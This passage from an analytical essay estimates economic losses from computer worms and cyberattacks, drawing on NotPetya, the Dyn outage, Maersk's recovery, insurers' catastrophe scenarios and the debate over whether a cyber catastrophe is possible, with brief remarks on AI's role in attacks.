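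Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found in *Pirates without Borders* that the disruption spread from the firms NotPetya hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Multiplying the six companies' reported costs of $2.3 billion by four gives about $9 billion, so the White House figure is at least plausible. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the six companies are not all the victims and reported costs are not the same as lost profits.

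Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. Diversity among suppliers can therefore reduce the harm a worm does, even if the worm infects just as many hosts.

### When many firms depend on one

Geer and colleagues argue in a 2020 paper on market concentration that a failure does far more damage when one large, well-connected provider serves a market than when many small ones share it. Their main example is the 2016 attack on Dyn, a company that handled domain name lookups for other firms. Attackers flooded Dyn with traffic from devices infected with Mirai, such as cameras and video recorders, disrupting 69 online companies, including Netflix, Spotify and Twitter. The harm to those companies had little to do with the value of the infected devices.

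Geer and colleagues compare this with a world in which each company runs its own address service. Each service would be less efficient and easier to overwhelm, but an attack on Airbnb's would not affect Spotify.

An analysis of security incidents by the firms RiskRecon and Cyentia found that the median incident confined to one organisation cost $77,200, while the median incident that spread to others cost $999,500. For each organisation where an incident began, about eight others downstream were affected. Nine organisations therefore lost about 13 times as much as one, or roughly 1.4 times as much each.

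That is somewhat faster than proportional growth. The gap is wider among the most expensive incidents. At the 95th percentile, an incident with one victim cost $16 million and one with several cost $417 million, 26 times as much. Incidents that spread tend to start at larger companies, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of connections between companies.

Harm can also grow more slowly than the size of an incident. Studies of data breaches by Jacobs and by Romanosky found that a breach exposing ten times as many records costs less than ten times as much. But stolen records are a different kind of harm from halted work, because customers can keep trading after their records are stolen.

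Researchers in a study published by Columbia SIPA (2020) estimated how a shock to each of 1,000 firms would spread through its business connections to the wider economy, and ranked the firms by the total loss. Some banks were near the top, but Amazon came first, closely followed by Apple, Comcast and AT&T. The researchers called such firms "too interconnected to fail". Likewise, even if a worm can enter only 1% of hosts, those hosts may include servers on which the other 99% depend.

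Large providers usually have better security, so each attack is less likely to succeed, but they also attract more attacks. Geer and colleagues imagine a small firm that stops 75% of attacks and a large provider that stops 99.9%. If the firm would face one attack on its own, it is safer with the provider only if the provider faces no more than 287, because the provider's chance of stopping all 287 is 0.999²⁸⁷, or about 75%. This assumes that the attacks are independent and that one successful attack on the provider exposes every customer. The case for moving everyone to a guarded platform therefore depends on how many more attacks the platform will face, as well as on how well its owner maintains it.

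### What Maersk could rebuild

The harm also depends on how quickly victims recover. At Maersk, about 150 servers called domain controllers kept the records of who could log in to what. WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018) explains that each served as a backup for the others, but NotPetya wiped all but one at the same time. The remaining server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived.

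The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data to Maersk's recovery team in England. None of the office's staff had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) quotes WIRED's description of the drive as the key to the whole recovery. Without the drive, the same number of machines would have been infected, but the loss would probably have been much larger.

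Maersk also fell back on manual work. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company handled only about 20% less cargo during the ten days it took to rebuild the network. Dividing $300 million by the 49,000 machines Maersk reinstalled gives about $6,000 each, far less than the average for NotPetya as a whole.

Organisations differ in how well they can work without computers. A shipping company can take bookings by telephone for a while, but a bank cannot process millions of card payments by hand. Manual work also helps less when suppliers and customers lose their systems in the same week.

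### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers need to know how bad a future event could be, and their estimates vary even more than those for past worms. In a 2015 scenario for Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, a cyberattack that blacks out the northeastern United States costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. A 2017 Lloyd's report estimated that an attack on a cloud provider, which rents out computing power to other companies, would cost $53 billion on average, with a range of $15 billion to $121 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *The $120bn threat*. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that an attack on the global financial system could cost $3.5 trillion over five years.

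These totals cover different events, places and periods, so they do not show that the risk has grown. The American Academy of Actuaries ran six extreme scenarios through one economic model to make them comparable. The model counts losses in the sectors hit first and losses that spread from them to the rest of the economy. The Academy concluded that the losses would be large and very uncertain but generally insurable.

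A more direct estimate for worms comes from a survey of 93 cyber-risk experts by Munich Re, a reinsurer, and CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk. TechIntelPro's *CyberCube and Munich Re 2025 Systemic Cyber Risks Report Summary* (2025) reports that the experts think a severe malware event could infect 25% of the world's systems. They therefore think malware could spread much further than any worm since Morris, none of which has infected much more than 1% of the hosts on the internet.

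If a worm infected 250 million PCs, the loss would be $250 billion at $1,000 per machine, or nearly $1.6 trillion at Code Red's $6,300. The $1,000 figure is probably the better guide for a worm that infects so many machines, because a typical home laptop is worth less to the economy than a company server. But neither figure includes the extra harm from losing so many machines at once.

### Whether a cyber catastrophe is possible

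James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, thinks people should rarely, if ever, talk about cyber catastrophe. In *Rethinking Cybersecurity*, he writes that cyberattacks pose no existential risk. In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (CSIS, 2020), he defines a catastrophe as an event with mass casualties and destruction, and observes that no cyberattack had caused one in the 25 years since people began predicting it.

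Lewis gives three main reasons. Most states and all non-state groups lack the skill for an attack that causes physical damage. The states that have it fear retaliation. And modern economies are harder to damage than they look, because people repair or work around what is broken. He cites the strategic bombing of the Second World War as a precedent. Planners expected it to break civilian morale and production, but resistance hardened and factories resumed work.

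In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024), Johansmeyer accepts a looser definition of catastrophe and reaches a similar conclusion by comparing financial losses. The paper puts cyber catastrophe losses since 1998 at $310 billion, against about $4.3 trillion from natural disasters between 1998 and 2021. WannaCry reached around 150 countries and cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian cost around $100 billion even though most of its damage was in Florida and the Carolinas.

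Johansmeyer's 2026 paper puts the cost of natural disasters in 2024 at about $320 billion, while his slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026), give $635.8 billion and do not explain the difference. By either figure, natural disasters in that one year cost about as much as all the cyber catastrophes on his list, or more.

Johansmeyer's explanation is that people can reverse the damage from a cyberattack more easily. In 2015 attackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. In 2021 Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week, and workers had to replace over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers. Johansmeyer (2025) later found that power cuts caused by cyberattacks had been milder and easier to remedy than people feared, and had not led to significant civil unrest.

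He therefore rejects the $3.5 trillion Lloyd's scenario, which would require one event more than ten times as costly as all the cyber catastrophes of the previous 25 years combined. He also thinks exaggerated fears keep investors out of cyber insurance. He works as a broker in that market, so he has an interest in this conclusion, though insurers and security firms may have an interest in the opposite one.

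Control Global's *A critical look at the CSIS Report "Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe"* (2020) objects that peacetime attacks are a poor guide to what states would do to each other's physical infrastructure in a war. It adds that Russia and China have already placed malware in the American power grid. Lewis agrees that both countries could do serious damage and says they hold back because they fear retaliation, so the two pieces are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

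Lewis's 2020 claim that no one had ever died from a cyberattack is out of date. In 2025 a London hospital trust said that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death the year before. One death is far from a catastrophe, but it shows that the harm is not always reversible.

The more serious problem is that two of Lewis's three reasons concern the attackers. One, a shortage of skill, restates premise 3 of the diversity argument, and AI models are already supplying some of that skill. The other, fear of retaliation, restrains states much more than it does anonymous hobbyists. Past false alarms are also weak evidence against the results of the 2026 exploit tests, though Lewis complains, fairly, that people had predicted for over a decade that non-state groups would soon acquire advanced capabilities.

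Economic resilience is the reason that depends least on the attacker, and it is the best support for Lewis and Johansmeyer. Their record shows that societies have absorbed every cyberattack so far. But no worm with many exploits and a destructive payload has hit most organisations together, so the record does not show what would happen if one did. One infrastructure failure can also cause another, as when a power cut stops the telephone network that repair crews need.

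Writers on AI risk do not generally rely on host diversity to limit such harm. Halstead and Righetti put more weight on how hard exploits are to make, and Guan and colleagues argue that adaptive worms remove much of the protection that diversity once gave.

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, discusses cyberattacks mainly in terms of AI's ability to find flaws and write malicious code. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The 2025 edition warned that if banks and hospitals all rely on a few AI models, one flaw could make many of them fail at the same time. Neither argument includes the variety of hosts as an upper limit on harm.

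Whether the damage from a very large attack could be reversed, and how easily, depends on what the worm destroys. If it erases files, owners with clean backups can restore them, though they may have to wait for technicians. If it ruins hardware, as Weaver and Paxson imagined, owners need new machines. Manufacturers ship roughly 250 million PCs a year, so replacing that many would take about a year's production, even if the factories' own computers still worked.
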